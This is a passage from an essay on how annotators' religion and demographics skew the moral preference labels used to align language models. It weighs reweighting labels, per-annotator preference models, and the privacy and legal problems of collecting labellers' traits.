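Even the reweighted model's two-point advantage may not come from demographics. In the unweighted version, people who had rated more answers had more influence, and the reweighting also removed that imbalance.

### Keeping outlooks separate

A developer can avoid choosing a single set of weights by keeping the labels from each outlook separate. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes replacing the single preference predictor usual in RLHF with one for each annotator, built by mixing a few shared components in different proportions. The developer then selects a jury from these simulated annotators. If the annotators were philosophers, she could form a jury that is 80% theist for one purpose and 22% theist for another without collecting new labels.

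Separate labels also preserve information about disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* describes a finding that models trained on merged labels are rewarded equally for a decisive choice whether or not annotators agreed. A developer might prefer a model that reflects the sharp disagreement between theist and atheist philosophers on assisted dying.

The method can't add the views of people missing from the pool. A jury drawn from 22 theists can include many simulated believers, but they will all be copies of the same 22 people. The developer also has to group the labels by a trait relevant to the question. *MoReBench* has 30 scenarios for each of five moral theories, but a philosopher's moral theory is a poor guide to their views on abortion. Grouping labels by religious tradition would separate those views much better.

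### Publishing labellers' traits

All of these corrections require information that developers often don't publish. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies collect preference data, found that Google's Gemini reports mention considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for some data, but don't make clear whether that included the preference data. The list doesn't include religion or politics.

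Some academic datasets collect much more information about their annotators. For *MFTCXplain* (2025), a test of models' moral reasoning about hate speech, each annotator answered questions about politics, religion, income, sexual orientation, personality and moral foundations. This information is well suited to judging moral labels because it covers general moral views as well as demographic traits. But the dataset has two annotators for Portuguese and one each for Persian, Italian and English. When a language has only one annotator, nobody can tell whether a label reflects her politics, her religion or a personal quirk, and reweighting is impossible because there are no other annotators to give more or less weight.

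A developer with a larger pool of philosophers could ask them some of the PhilPapers questions and store the answers with their labels. She should be careful about using those answers as weights. If she weights labels on abortion so that the labellers' opinions on abortion match a poll, she will mostly reproduce the poll's results at much greater expense. The answers are more useful for finding cases where labellers with different general views agree.

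### Objections to correcting the pool

One objection is that choosing the target population is itself a moral choice. Weighting philosophers to match US adults gives no say to Nigerians, and weighting them to match the world gives Americans about 4% of the say over a product that many of them use. Hadfield and Konya accept that counting every person equally in their own index is such a choice. They suggest that a survey on AI governance could reasonably weight countries by their influence on regulation.

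The best reply is that using equal weights also means choosing a target population, namely whichever philosophers accepted the job, and that target is harder to defend than US adults or the world. A developer who names her target at least gives critics a specific choice to dispute. She can also calculate the labels for several targets and see whether the choice matters. By the earlier estimates, a weighted majority of philosophers would call early abortion permissible unless theists had more than about 89% of the weight. The choice of target would therefore change the percentages a great deal but often leave the majority verdict the same.

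A more serious objection is that matching the public may discard the knowledge the developer hired experts for. A museum that weighted its geologists to match public opinion on the age of the Earth would get worse answers.

But the weights depend on philosophers' religion, not their opinion on the question. The labels still all come from trained philosophers, and theist philosophers know the arguments about euthanasia as well as atheist ones do. This reply is weaker if philosophers became atheists by studying the arguments about God's existence, since reweighting would then discount their views because of something they had learned. A developer who is unsure can keep both sets of labels, using the equally weighted ones as evidence about the right answer and the reweighted ones to estimate what a wider population would think.

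Finally, asking labellers about religion and politics raises problems of privacy and discrimination, especially in small pools. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic language, lists each annotator's age group, gender, country, political leaning, religion and sexuality, and separately gives their job or degree programme. Each language has only a few annotators, so a classmate could probably recognise some of them. If a developer published the religion, politics, gender and region of 53 philosophers, using the same 24 cells as before, about five of them would have a unique combination and so be easy to identify. A conservative among them would have reason to worry, given how many philosophers admit that they would sometimes discriminate.

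A quota could also be unlawful where employers are not allowed to choose workers by religion, and it gives applicants a reason to lie. Eckman and colleagues note that annotators sometimes give inaccurate information about themselves, and a secular philosopher who needs the money might claim to believe in God if the only places left were for theists.

Reweighting avoids some of these problems, because the developer can hire and pay people without knowing their religion and ask about it afterwards. The PhilPapers Survey was anonymous by default and let respondents skip any question, and about 99% of them still answered the one about God, so philosophers seem willing to answer under these conditions. A developer could follow the same rules, have an outside organisation hold the answers and calculate the weights, and publish only totals for the whole pool. Outside researchers could not then reweight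 the labels themselves, but they could ask that organisation to do it.
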